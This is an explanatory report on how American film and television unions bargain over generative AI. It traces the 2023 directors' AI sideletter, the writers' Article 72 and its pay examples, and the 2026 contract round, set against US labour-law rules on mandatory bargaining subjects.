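# AI terms in film union contracts: how they are negotiated and why protections differ between guilds

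## How studio contracts are bargained and whom they bind

Writers, actors and directors at the major American film and television companies work under contracts that their unions negotiate with those companies as a group. The contracts set minimum pay for each kind of work, the payments due when a company reuses a film, and many working conditions. Since 2023 they have also included rules on artificial intelligence. These rules differ between unions, partly because of a bargaining system that is much older than the technology.

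Generative AI (GAI in the contracts) is software trained on large collections of text, images, sound or video to produce new material of the same kind. A studio could use it to draft a scene, copy an actor's voice or create a convincing actor who never existed. These uses affect work represented by different unions.

### The studios and the unions

The employers bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), a trade association. *Securing Workers' Futures* (Kyriakoudes, 2024), a law-review comment on the 2023 strikes, lists Netflix, Amazon, Apple, Disney, Warner Brothers, NBC Universal, Paramount and Sony among the companies it represents. According to the AMPTP's *Members, History, and Mission*, the association dates from 1982, when it combined several bodies that had negotiated separately, and it now bargains for 300 production entities. The AMPTP counts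 58 industry-wide agreements.

Writers have two unions, the Writers Guild of America West and the Writers Guild of America East, which together have more than 11,000 members. They appoint one committee and negotiate one contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), which covers writers for screen, television and new media, according to WGA East's *About the 2020 MBA Negotiations*.

The Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA) says it has about 160,000 members, including actors and several other kinds of performer. Its contracts with the studios, the TV/Theatrical Contracts, cover films, scripted prime-time drama and streaming. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors, assistant directors and unit production managers; the last two run the schedule and budget of a shoot. Most of the crew, including camera operators, editors and costumers,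 belong to the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), and drivers belong to the Teamsters. All of these people work "for the same handful of employers", according to a joint statement by the unions (DGA, 2023). The same company may therefore owe different duties to the writer, the lead actor and the editor of one film, each under a separate contract.

### One bargaining round

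The writers' 2026 round is a useful example because little went wrong in it. According to the WGA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a round starts with a survey of members, after which the leaders of the two guilds appoint a negotiating committee. The WGA (2025) announced the committee on 7 November 2025, almost six months before the old contract expired. The committee then drew up a "pattern of demands", a list of general aims without detailed proposals. According to WGA East's *Pattern of Demands*, the committee, the governing bodies of both guilds and finally the combined membership must approve the list. In March 2026 more than 97% of the members who voted approved it, as reported in TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda That Addresses Pay, Health Care and AI*. One of the aims was to "expand the MBA's AI protections", and it was up to the committee to decide what that meant in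 contract language.

The other unions prepare for bargaining in different ways. SAG-AFTRA members put forward proposals at "wages and working conditions" meetings, which produced "a very long list" in 2025, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The negotiating committee then votes on priorities and sends a package to the union's National Board, according to *Contract Negotiation Process* by Solidarity Movement, a group of members. The DGA (2026) had a committee of 70 and spent more than 18 months on preparation, research and talks.

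The writers' talks opened on 16 March 2026. If they had stalled, the guilds could have held a strike authorisation vote, in which members allow their leaders to call a strike later but do not commit to striking. In April 2023, 97.85% of participating writers voted yes. The WGA's *Strike Authorization Vote* describes such a vote as a way to show resolve as well as to prepare. The AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, said in its *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* that the vote had "always been part of the WGA's plan", and complained that the guild had announced it before the two sides exchanged proposals. Both accounts can be true, because a strike threat can put pressure on the studios even when they expect it.

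In 2026 the studios and the writers' union took less than three weeks to reach a tentative agreement, on 4 April, and the writers' committee approved it unanimously (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). A tentative agreement binds no one until the union has approved it. The actors' union reached its own tentative agreement on 2 May, and the AMPTP withheld the details until the union's board had seen them (AMPTP, 2026, *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review*). The board endorsed the deal and sent it to the members (Hazelton, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers*).

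Union members have the final vote on a contract, but most members of the writers' and actors' unions did not vote on the 2026 contracts that set their AI terms. The writers ratified theirs by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026). By the figures in Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*, fewer than half the members voted, about half the number who voted in 2023. The actors approved theirs with 91.42% of the ballots, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

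The memorandum of agreement (MOA) sets the final terms by putting the negotiated changes into contract language. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the WGA warns that the MOA prevails wherever the two differ, and that every provision of the 2023 contract stands unless the new deal amended it. Understanding the writers' AI rules in 2026 therefore requires reading the 2023 contract and the 2026 MOA together, rather than relying on a union's announcement.

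### When a contract runs out

If a contract expires before the parties agree on a new one, its terms continue while they bargain, according to the National Labor Relations Board's guide *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*. The board (NLRB) is the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law. Work can go on under the old terms for weeks or months.

Either side can also apply pressure through a strike or lockout. A party that wants to end or change a contract must give 60 days' written notice, and no strike or lockout may begin until the notice period ends or the contract expires, whichever is later. Strike votes therefore cluster around expiry dates. The writers' contract expired on 1 May 2023, and the next morning they began a strike of nearly 150 days against every company that had signed the 2020 agreement. During a strike, the MBA suspends writers' individual employment contracts,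 but companies must keep paying residuals for the reuse of earlier work.

If the parties bargain in good faith but reach a true deadlock, called an impasse, the employer may impose its last offer without the union's agreement. The union can challenge this before the NLRB, and the standard for impasse is demanding. In February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Board's finding that a Florida orchestra had declared impasse too early and unlawfully imposed its final offer, according to the legal blog Labor Relations Update.

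### What the law obliges the parties to discuss

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, once employees have chosen a union, that union represents everyone in the bargaining unit, and the employer may not bypass it. Lawyers call this exclusive representation. The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* lists dealing directly with employees among the things an employer may not do. A studio could not, for instance, settle general terms for digital copies with each actor individually, unless the union's contract left the matter to individual consent.

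The employer and the union must also bargain in good faith, which means meeting at reasonable times, supplying relevant information and making a sincere effort to find common ground. Neither side has to agree to a proposal or make a concession, so a studio may reject a proposal on AI after considering it.

The duty to bargain covers only mandatory subjects, which are "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Most other lawful matters are permissive. *Mandatory Subjects of Bargaining* (2022), from Clean Slate for Worker Power, a labour-law reform project at Harvard, notes that Congress did not write this distinction into the Act. The Supreme Court drew it in 1958, in a case about the manufacturer Borg-Warner. Either side may hold out on a mandatory subject until talks reach an impasse. Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining* explains that either side may also propose a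 permissive subject, but breaks the law by insisting on it to the point of impasse, even in good faith.

If a studio's use of AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, writers may lawfully strike over it. If it is a permissive subject, they may raise it, but the studio may decline to discuss it.

### Where new technology falls

The Act does not settle whether introducing new technology is a mandatory subject of bargaining. Courts reason from two Supreme Court decisions that are hard to reconcile. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its unionised maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in similar conditions. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a company cancelled a contract with a customer after a dispute over fees and dismissed the people who had worked on it. The Court found no duty to bargain over the decision,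 reasoning that such a decision requires bargaining only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. An employer that need not bargain over the decision must still bargain over its effects on employees, but the union has little to bargain with once the decision is made.

A film industry dispute about projectionists is one of the closest precedents for AI. Regal Cinemas decided to dismiss its IATSE projectionists and have theatre managers run the projectors, arguing that automation had left only a few minutes' work before each showing. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Regal Cinemas, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, Judge Henderson (2003) rejected the argument on the facts. Most of the advances in projection dated from the 1980s, none had occurred between 1995 and the dispute, and the managers were doing the same tasks the projectionists had done.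 Regal had moved the work to save on labour costs, so it had to bargain with the union. The court upheld an order to give the projectionists their jobs back.

That result is good for unions, but it doesn't settle the hardest case, in which a studio replaces a writer with a new AI system. Regal lost because no new machine had taken over the work, and the studio could argue that its AI system had. It might also cite a decision by the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, about a newspaper that went all-digital. In that case, even the Board members who sided with the union accepted that the change of format was a "core entrepreneurial decision" outside the duty to bargain.

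Kyriakoudes argues for the union side that an employer using AI to do what its writers or actors did before has changed only the source of its labour, not its business, which makes the case a modern *Fibreboard*. Kyriakoudes concedes in a footnote that the article does not address the objection that AI is an investment in equipment, which replaces labour and is not another form of it. This is the argument's weak point, because a court that accepted the objection would have much less reason to follow *Fibreboard*. The analogy looks strongest where a studio uses AI to produce the same script or voice more cheaply and weakest where the result is a new kind of product, though many real uses will involve some of each.

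The Board has not yet decided the question for AI. SAG-AFTRA tried to raise it in May 2025, when it filed a charge against Llama Productions, which had signed the union's contract for the video game *Fortnite*. The union alleged that Llama had replaced human performers' work with an AI-generated Darth Vader voice without notice or bargaining.

A second dispute is over whether a union has waived its right to bargain over certain decisions, which contracts often reserve to management. Regal's contracts let the company introduce new equipment and "automate", but the court refused to read those words as permission to give the projectionists' work to managers, because a waiver must be "clear and unmistakable". The Board reconsidered the test in *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (McFerran, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which sets the present standard. In an August 2026 memorandum, NLRB General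 Counsel Crystal Carey called for the Board to overturn that decision and return to a 2019 rule. The older rule would make it easier for employers to change working conditions without bargaining, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges*. Another firm, Jackson Lewis, notes that the Board has a new three-to-one Republican majority, but that existing precedent holds until the Board changes it.

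For the studios and the guilds, the uncertainty about mandatory subjects of bargaining matters most when a studio does something with AI that the contract does not address. They have bargained over AI since 2023 whether or not the law required it, and where their contracts contain a rule, that rule governs.

### Whom a contract binds, and what it guarantees

A union contract binds only the companies that have signed it, known as signatories. An AI film company that never signed has no duties under it, even if its films closely resemble a studio's. But a signatory cannot escape the contract simply by changing its name. The NLRB treats it as unlawful for a company to move its operations to a supposedly different business that is really the same one.

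Each contract also covers only its own bargaining unit, the group of workers the union represents, defined by the work they do. The MBA protects a person employed to write a script, but not the actor who speaks the lines. The NLRB treats the scope of the unit as a permissive subject, so a union may propose adding a new occupation to its contract but may not refuse to sign a deal without it. An employer that wants to move existing work out of the unit, however, generally must bargain over the change first, as the Regal case shows.

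Within those limits, the contract sets minimum terms. Minimum pay is called scale, and according to UC Press' *The Future of Work in Hollywood*, most workers earn only that, while someone with long experience and a good agent may get more. Nobody in the unit may agree to less, so a company would owe the full minimum even to a writer who offered to work for half. The AI terms are also minimums that a newcomer can rely on without having to ask, though a star can ask for stricter ones.

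Minimum pay and residuals are large enough to explain why the unions protect them. In 2025 the minimum for the story and script of a one-hour prime-time network episode was $46,759. Most writers' minimums rose by 1.5% in the first year of the 2026 contract and will rise by 3% in each of the next three. Residuals can exceed the original minimum. For a one-hour episode on Netflix or Amazon, they total $89,370 for the first three years of domestic and foreign streaming at the contract's first-year rates. Residuals were a response to an earlier technology. Writers and actors struck together in 1960 as studios sold their films to television, and Kyriakoudes recounts that the writers won their first residuals for theatrical films. If AI produces a script or performance without a covered worker, it is unclear whether anyone receives these payments.

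### The first deal and the later ones

The same association negotiates with each union in turn, so the first settlement of a cycle tends to shape the rest, which is known as pattern bargaining. In 2026, for example, the studios asked the writers for a five-year contract instead of the usual three and got four years, and the actors and directors then signed for four as well. The pattern gave the later unions a starting point, but they still got something in return for the longer term. According to SAG-AFTRA, the studios proposed the extra year for stability, and the union accepted only once they had made it worthwhile.

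The order of the talks is part of the tactics. SAG-AFTRA began first, on 9 February, but its talks recessed on 15 March, the day before the writers began theirs. SAG-AFTRA's talks resumed on 27 April, three days after the writers ratified their agreement. The law does not require a later union to follow an earlier one, and it limits how far unions can coordinate. According to the NLRB's *Collective bargaining*, a union may not make its acceptance of an offer for one unit conditional on identical offers to other units.

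One union can easily adopt the pay rise or contract length that another has negotiated. AI rules are harder to adopt, since a rule about who counts as the author of a script has little relevance to a camera assistant. Longer contracts also make the terms each union obtained more important, because either side may refuse to reopen them while the contract is in force. The writers' 2026 contract runs until 1 May 2030.

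### How unions enforce the terms

A union that believes a company refused to bargain can file a charge with the NLRB, as SAG-AFTRA did against Llama. If the union claims that a company broke the contract, for example by underpaying a residual or ignoring an AI rule, it normally starts by filing a grievance, which the two sides try to settle. If they fail, the claim can go to arbitration, a private hearing in which a neutral person decides whether the company broke the contract and what it owes. The 2026 writers' deal added five arbitrators to the Los Angeles panel, in place of four who had been removed, and provided five for New York.

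An arbitrator can apply only the terms the parties wrote, and a union can bring a claim only if it learns of the breach. The 2026 deal helps the guilds detect breaches involving residuals by funding joint audits by three guilds and requiring the major studios to report foreign and domestic revenue separately. A studio's internal use of AI leaves no such payment records to audit, so a duty to tell the worker or the union about that use can matter as much as the limit on it.

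## Spring 2023: the writers strike over AI and the directors settle first

When the writers' contract expired on 1 May 2023, the WGA (2023) published a two-page table that set its proposals beside the studios' replies. It wanted three limits on AI, all for projects under the MBA:

- AI could not write or rewrite literary material, the contract's term for scripts, treatments and other covered writing. A studio could not have software draft an episode, or revise a draft that a writer had handed in.
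- AI output could not serve as source material, meaning an existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts. Writers usually earn less for an adaptation than for an original script, so a studio might otherwise generate a rough story and hire a writer to "adapt" it.
- Companies could not use material written under the MBA to train AI.

The AMPTP rejected the proposals and offered annual meetings "to discuss advancements in technology". The table is the guild's own account, but Fortune (2023) also reported the offer of yearly meetings. The AMPTP publicly disputed the guild's pay figures but not its account of this response.

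The guild estimated that its proposals as a whole were worth about $429 million a year to writers, and the studios' offer about $86 million. AI was a small part of the table, and most of the entries dealt with pay, residuals and staffing. For example, the guild wanted at least six writers on a show's staff before a studio approved the series, and the AMPTP refused without a counter-offer. The guild had to ask for this separately because a rule against AI writing does not oblige a studio to employ any particular number of writers.

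### Why the studios resisted a rule

The proposal was older than the public excitement about chatbots. *My history with AI* (August, 2023), written during the strike by screenwriter and guild negotiating committee member John August, traces it to June 2022, when a data scientist and a friend were using an early version of OpenAI's GPT to write a screenplay. The scenes were bad, but the pair said they were working with a producer who had signed the guild's contract, and August could not tell who would count as the writer or whether anyone could copyright the result. He took the matter to guild staff that July. When the committee considered an AI proposal in November, just as ChatGPT appeared, some members wondered whether it was too early.

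In May, the studios thought it was still too early to set AI terms and preferred to wait until the next contract was due in 2026, according to Coyle (2023) in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles*. Their trade association, the AMPTP, gave fuller reasons in *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), three days after the guild's table came out. It argued that writers themselves wanted to use AI without changing how the guild determined credits, which was complicated because AI material "can't be copyrighted", so the subject needed much more discussion. The AMPTP added that AI could not receive a writing credit because the MBA's definition of a writer already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material.

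The last point was correct in that the definition kept software from being credited as a writer. But it did not stop a company from generating a first draft with software and paying a person only to rewrite it, which the guild feared. The guild was not asking for a general ban on AI. Michael Winship, the president of WGA East, told Fortune that writers were "not totally against AI" and could see uses for it.

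In August's blunter account of the private talks, the studios said that the technology was new and that they were not inclined to limit their future use of it. This is one side's account, but it is consistent with the AMPTP's offer of a yearly meeting, which would not have restricted any use. A new technology is also a reason to write a rule that expires soon, and a month later the studios agreed to such a rule with the directors.

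### The directors reach a deal

The AMPTP opened formal talks with the DGA on 10 May, eight days after the writers walked out. The writers' leaders believed the studios had planned this sequence. During the 2007–08 strike, the directors had reached their own agreement, which contained some of what the writers wanted. WGA's *The AMPTP Playbook Won’t Work* (2023), a letter to members dated 1 June, accused the studios of trying to repeat this by settling with the directors and then calling the writers unreasonable for wanting more. Axios' *Hollywood studios reach deal with directors in hopes of ending writers strike* (2023) also described the talks as a repeat of the 2007–08 approach.

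The directors and the studios reached their agreement on 3 June, and the DGA's board approved it unanimously three days later. Members ratified it on 23 June with 87% in favour. According to the DGA, 6,728 of 16,321 eligible members voted, its highest turnout for a ratification vote. TheWrap's *DGA Members Vote to Ratify New Contract With 87% Approval* reported 5,853 votes in favour, about 36% of eligible members.

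The deal was the first labour agreement with specific language on AI, according to Axios' *Hollywood attempts to set AI rules with DGA deal* (2023). It also raised most minimum salaries by 5%, 4% and 3.5% over three years and increased foreign streaming residuals on the largest services by 76%. Members were voting on a large package, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI terms.

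### What the directors' AI terms require

DGA and AMPTP's *Memorandum of Agreement for Directors Guild of America Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) contains about a page of AI terms in a sideletter, a letter attached to the main contract. The sideletter covers AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content based on those patterns", with ChatGPT-4, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 as examples. It excludes "traditional AI" built for specific functions, such as the tools that productions already used for computer graphics and visual effects. It has no test for whether an effects program is covered if it later gains a generative feature.

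#### Covered duties and the meaning of "person"

The firmest clause requires employers to assign the duties "customarily assigned to DGA-represented employees" to a person covered by the contract, and employers acknowledge in it that generative AI "does not constitute a person". The acknowledgement would do little alone, but combined with the assignment requirement it stops a company from arguing that software can hold the job.

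A studio therefore cannot have an AI system direct an episode or replace the first assistant director. The letter also reaffirms the directors' older creative rights. According to a DGA summary for television, only the assigned director may direct a film, and a film may have only one director at a time, with few exceptions. These rules would make it hard for a studio to give a few scenes to a machine and leave the rest to the director.

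The clause does not set how many people a studio must employ. If scheduling software allowed one assistant director to do the work of two, the studio could employ one and still comply, unless another part of the contract required the second. Staffing rules are separate and do not cover every production. The same memorandum exempts lower-budget variety, game and similar shows made for subscription streaming from a minimum-staffing rule for associate directors and stage managers. The word "customarily" leaves another gap, because no one has customarily done tasks that exist only because of AI, such as writing prompts for a video generator.

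The guild has sometimes described this clause too broadly. In an October 2023 email to members, reproduced in The Ankler's *DGA-WGA in War of Words*, it claimed that members had a guarantee that generative AI "cannot be used to perform your jobs". The sideletter contains no such guarantee and expressly provides for employees who use AI in their work.

#### Consultation with the director

An employer must consult the employee about any decision to use generative AI "in connection with creative elements", "consistent with the requirements of the Basic Agreement". Those requirements come from an older clause, 7-202. Under the DGA contract text, the company must inform the director of proposals as soon as practicable, and a director who is reasonably available takes part in all decisions on creative elements. The producer must also consider the director's advice in good faith, according to a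 DGA summary for feature directors.

The clause forbids a studio from using AI on creative elements without consulting the director, but once it has consulted properly, it may go ahead over the director's objection. For example, a studio that wanted to fill a stadium with AI-generated spectators would have to discuss it with the director, but could still do so if the director argued for hiring extras.

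Members disagreed about how much the right to consultation would protect them. Ivy Kagan Bierman, a labour lawyer, said in TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* that the entertainment industry understands consultation to mean more than notice, and that the DGA could file a grievance if a company merely announced its plans. In Loeb & Loeb's *The AI Language in DGA’s Deal Is Stronger Than You Think* (2023), Bierman said that a duty to notify, by contrast, would give directors no involvement in the decision. Warren Leight, a television showrunner who belonged to both the writers' and directors' guilds, told TheWrap that the right to consultation "has always been code for 'get lost'".

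Both descriptions are plausible. The director gains a hearing, and a company that skips it breaks the contract. But bad faith is hard to prove when a producer has listened and then done what the studio intended, and a well-known director will get more from the same meeting than a newcomer. The right under Clause 7-202 also starts only when the company hires the director, so it does not cover AI that the studio used earlier, while developing the project.

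#### The employee's own use of AI

The sideletter gives directors only a right to be heard about the studio's use of AI, but it gives the studio a veto over theirs. A director or assistant director who wants to use AI must follow company policies on matters such as ethics, privacy, security and copyright. The company may require the employee to obtain consent first, and it may reject any use that could damage its ability to copyright or exploit the work. The AI section of the guild's summary for members, DGA (2023), omits these restrictions.

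#### Meetings, training and the expiry date

The remaining terms require the companies to talk to the DGA about AI, but not to change their plans as a result. Twice a year they must discuss their current and intended uses of generative AI with the guild, and every AMPTP company involved in developing or using it in production must send at least one senior executive. The guild may also request meetings with each company twice a year to review information about that company's plans, under confidentiality agreements. These terms go further than the annual meeting the writers had turned down, because the guild can learn about a use of AI before it reaches a set.

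The directors' protections are weakest on training. The parties agreed to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" when a company uses material directed by DGA members to train a system that will create new film or television content. Under this letter, a studio may train on a director's films without permission and owes nothing unless later talks produce a payment. Five weeks earlier, the writers had asked the same companies for a ban on training.

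In DGA, the guild describes the meetings in one line, saying the two sides will "discuss and negotiate over AI". But the verbs in the sideletter are "discuss" and "review". A duty to negotiate would give the union a stronger complaint if a company simply listened.

The parties set the letter to expire on 30 June 2026, unless they agreed to extend it, because AI was still at a stage of "exploration, experimentation, and innovation". They renewed the letter's safeguards in the 2026 contract, according to the DGA.

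The extras in the stadium example gain nothing from the letter because the DGA does not represent them. The actors' and writers' unions still had no new agreements when the directors ratified theirs.

### Did settling first weaken the writers?

Some writers immediately criticized the directors' deal. Fortune (2023) reported that screenwriter Amy Berg complained that the directors had used the power of the writers' strike to get their deal, and that the AMPTP had broken off talks with the writers to make it. Writer Steven DeKnight accused the DGA of going along with the studios' old tactics. Some directors also thought their guild should have held out. Larry Charles, who directed *Borat*, called the agreement "quite a good deal" but voted against it because he did not want to leave the other unions behind.

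The writers' guild was more careful in public. In *Onward* (2023), the WGA congratulated the directors' negotiators, declined to comment on the terms of their deal and told members that its own positions had not changed since 1 May. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, rejected the idea that another union's deal could bind the actors, according to TV Technology's *Directors Guild of America Settles with Studios*.

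The studios tried to use the directors' deal as a pattern. They wanted the writers and actors to accept similar terms, including the assurance that AI would not take over human duties, according to Hey SoCal's *WGA suggests studios should break from AMPTP negotiating pact*. This failed on AI, as the writers stayed on strike until late September and won specific rules on AI-written material. It is impossible to know whether they would have won those rules sooner had the directors waited, but the early deal at least gave the studios a reason to think they could hold out.

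The DGA defended itself partly by saying that it had never claimed to act alone. When the board approved the deal, DGA president Lesli Linka Glatter credited the other guilds' solidarity, saying in a statement, "We don't bargain in a vacuum". This is consistent with much of Berg's point about who had supplied the pressure. In the October email, sent two days after the writers ratified their contract, the guild also credited more than a year and a half of preparation. It pointed out that it had been the first union to negotiate AI protections, and argued that articles misrepresenting its contract divided the guilds and helped only the studios. One industry insider told The Ankler that the directors could have got more by striking, or even by holding a strike authorisation vote.

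*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), on a Harvard law journal's blog, argues that AI threatened directors less than other film workers and that the DGA's main concern was to keep its members in the creative process. On that view, a rule about duties and a right to consultation were enough for directors. The argument is weaker for assistant directors and unit production managers, whose scheduling and budgeting work seems easier to automate than directing.

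On pay, later events supported the critics. In January 2024 the studios agreed to add a streaming performance bonus to the directors' contract, like the one the writers had won, according to LaborPress. The revised terms also increased the first-year raise for directors of pay-television and high-budget streaming dramas from 3% to 5%, Bleeding Cool reported. Those directors had accepted the lower figure in June 2023 in return for paid days in post-production. The directors gained these improvements without striking, after the writers and actors had been on strike for months.

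## September 2023: what the writers' settlement says about AI text

The writers were still on strike when the directors ratified their contract in June 2023. Their strike lasted 148 days, from 2 May to 26 September, and they could return to work on 27 September, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* gives 146 days, counting only to the tentative agreement. WGA members voted on the deal between 2 and 9 October.

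By the WGA's estimate, the contract was worth $233 million a year to writers, somewhat less than halfway from the studios' May offer to the guild's own proposals. The memorandum of agreement is 94 pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* (2023). The AI terms, in a new Article 72 of the MBA, take up less than three of those pages.

### How the AI terms moved during the strike

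The studios changed their position on AI most between May and August. On 1 May they offered only yearly meetings about technology. They made a new offer on 11 August, 102 days into the strike, and published it on 22 August after a meeting between the guild's negotiators and four studio chief executives.

In that offer, set out in AMPTP (2023), the studios agreed that text produced by generative AI would not count as literary material, and that a writer given such text would not lose pay, credit or "separated rights". These are rights that the writer of original material keeps after a studio owns the script, such as payments for sequels. Companies would tell writers when AI had produced the text. The studios also accepted the guild's demand that no writer should have to use AI to write.

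The guild replied two days later, in the WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023), that it had seen real movement on AI but not enough. For example, it said, the companies still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI that would write new film content. In an undated statement, the AMPTP said that the sides were close on AI and that the guild had not responded when asked to identify "any remaining holes" in the offer, although the guild's letter had named one. Still, both accounts suggest that the dispute over AI had narrowed a great deal since May.

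AI was among the last issues the two sides settled. The heads of four major studios joined the talks in the final week, and the AI wording was still a major sticking point that Saturday, although the remaining dispute was largely over fine print, according to The Daily Beast.

The final text keeps the main AI terms of the August offer. It adds several that were missing from the published details of that offer, including twice-yearly meetings, a promise not to evade the rules and a clause on training. In the last weeks of the strike, the guild made larger gains on other subjects, such as a bonus for widely watched streaming shows.

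Some of the wording closely resembles the directors' June letter, including the definition of generative AI and the terms giving the company control over an employee's own use of it. The studios therefore partly succeeded in using the directors' deal as a pattern. The writers' main addition was a set of rules on pay and credit, which the directors' letter lacks.

### A definition in place of a prohibition

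In the memorandum published by the WGA (2023), the companies agree that neither generative AI nor "traditional AI", such as visual-effects software, is a person. Neither can therefore be a "writer", and the text they produce is not literary material "under this or any prior MBA". Because the rule also covers prior agreements, a studio cannot claim that a script it generated with AI before the strike is literary material.

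In May, the guild asked for a rule that AI could not write or rewrite literary material. Coyle listed that rule among the terms of the September deal, but Article 72 does not contain it. The contract lets a studio generate a script with AI and only denies that script the standing it gives to a person's writing.

Whether AI text counts as literary material matters because the MBA ties pay and credit to who wrote what, and in what order. Since a machine's draft does not count, the first person to work on it is the first writer, rather than a second writer doing a rewrite.

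The definition does not guarantee that a studio will hire a person. The directors' letter requires employers to assign customary duties to someone covered by the contract, but Article 72 has no such clause for writers. If a studio filmed an AI-generated script without employing a writer, the article would deny the software a credit but would not require the studio to pay anyone. Copyright is probably the greater deterrent, since the AMPTP had argued in May that nobody can copyright AI material.

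### AI drafts that a company gives to a writer

Most of the article's practical force is in paragraph C. It applies when a company gives a writer text that generative AI produced, nobody has previously published or exploited the text, and the company instructs the writer to use it as the basis for literary material. Four rules then follow:

- The company must tell the writer that AI produced the text.
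- The text is not "assigned material", the contract's term for material that a company supplies for a writer to work from, which can reduce the fee.
- The text is not source material when the guild determines credit.
- The company cannot use the text to disqualify the writer from separated rights.

The guild has described the first rule more broadly than the contract does. Its table of the deal terms and later guidance, such as WGA East's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, say that a company must disclose "any" material that AI generated or that incorporates AI-generated material. The memorandum prevails, and it requires disclosure only of written material that the company tells the writer to build on. Under paragraph C, a studio that showed a writer AI-generated concept art would not have to disclose that AI made it. The rule is less clear for an outline in which an executive had included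 a few AI-generated paragraphs, because the article does not define how much AI text makes a document "produced by GAI".

The exception for published text could have let a company put a generated story online and later hire a writer to adapt it as if it were an existing novel. The companies therefore promised not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". To win a claim that a company broke this promise, the guild would have to prove that evasion was the company's purpose. That would be easy if the story had appeared on an obscure website for a week, and much harder if the company had sold it as a book.

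### A rewrite at the guild's minimum rates

The memorandum gives an example of the case the guild had feared. A company gives Writer A a complete screenplay produced by AI, supplies nothing else and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay the minimum for a screenplay rather than a rewrite, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts without assigned material.

At the rates in the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), which apply until 1 May 2027, those payments are $103,822 and $23,077 for a film costing $5 million or more, a total of $126,899. The minimum for an ordinary rewrite is $46,152. The guild's schedule lists the $23,077 payment under "Story included in Screenplay", while the wage table in AMPTP (2026) labels it "No Assigned Material".

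The larger sum covers two drafts, $92,305 for the first and $34,594 for the second, so the two sums are not quite comparable. But the writer still earns twice as much for the first draft alone as for a rewrite.

In the memorandum's second example, a company gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay, the script of a television episode. The company must pay for both the story and the teleplay, as if the writer had started from nothing. The table compares the minimum payments in each example with what the company might have paid if the AI text had counted as earlier work.

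| Job | Minimum under Article 72 | Minimum if the AI text counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay, film costing $5 million or more | $126,899 | $46,152 (rewrite) | $80,747 |
| Screenplay, film costing less than $5 million | $61,990 | $30,273 (rewrite) | $31,717 |
| One-hour network prime-time episode | $47,460 | $31,225 (teleplay only) | $16,235 |

Writer A also has the only claim to the writing credit so far, because Writer A's script is the film's only literary material. If the company later hires Writer B to rewrite that script, it owes Writer B at least $46,152, and the guild must consider Writer A's script when it decides Writer B's credit. Besides recognition, credit gives the writers of a cinema film a share of residuals, which are 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts from markets such as television and streaming.

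It is less certain what would have happened without the article. The AMPTP gave a hint in August, when it pointed out that its offer gave writers more protection than they would have if a studio handed them a script bought from a British writer working outside the MBA. A studio could have argued that an AI script was like the British one. Writer A would then have received a rewrite fee, and the AI draft would have counted as source material, which might have denied the writer separated rights.

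The guild could have replied that software already fell outside the older contract's definition of a writer. An arbitrator might have accepted that, or might have compromised by awarding the screenplay minimum without the extra $23,077. Under Article 72, the writer doesn't have to make that argument.

The rule discourages AI drafts by removing the saving on minimum pay. It does less for writers who earn well above the minimum. A studio could offer such a writer less than usual because a draft already exists, and it would comply as long as the fee stayed above $126,899. The studio might still want the AI draft for speed, or to show a writer what it has in mind.

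### The writer's own use of AI

A writer who wants to use generative AI must first get the company's consent and must follow its policies on matters such as privacy and copyright. The company may refuse, for example if this could make the script harder to copyright or exploit. The policies also apply to scripts a company buys from professional writers.

If the company consents to a writer using AI, the script counts as literary material even if it includes AI text. The writer keeps full pay and credit, which settles the question about credits that the AMPTP had raised in May. A writer who used AI secretly would break the contract and, without that consent, could not rely on this protection.

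A company may not require a writer, "as a condition of employment", to use a program that generates what would otherwise be literary material. The article gives ChatGPT as an example. But a company may require a writer to use a program that does not generate written material, such as a plagiarism checker.

This protects writers from having to use the software but not from having to work with its output. An executive can have ChatGPT write a screenplay and assign it to a writer under paragraph C. The article entitles the writer to the higher fee and a disclosure, but not to different source material. A writer who objects to working from AI text may have to turn down the job.

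### Training: rights reserved on both sides

The guild had asked for a ban on using MBA-covered material to train AI. In the settlement, both sides instead acknowledge that the law is "uncertain and rapidly developing" and reserve all their rights, except where Article 72 expressly provides otherwise.

In the paragraph's example, a writer with "reserved rights" under Article 16.B, the part of the MBA on rights in television material, may still assert that training AI on the writer's work falls within those rights and that the law does not otherwise permit it. The guild may assert this on the writer's behalf.

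A reservation like this keeps the studios from arguing later that writers gave up their claims by signing the contract. It creates no new right, though, and the studios can still argue that owning a script entitles them to train AI on it. Coyle reported that the deal did not prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they owned. The contract did not expressly permit such training either, and it left the dispute to the courts.

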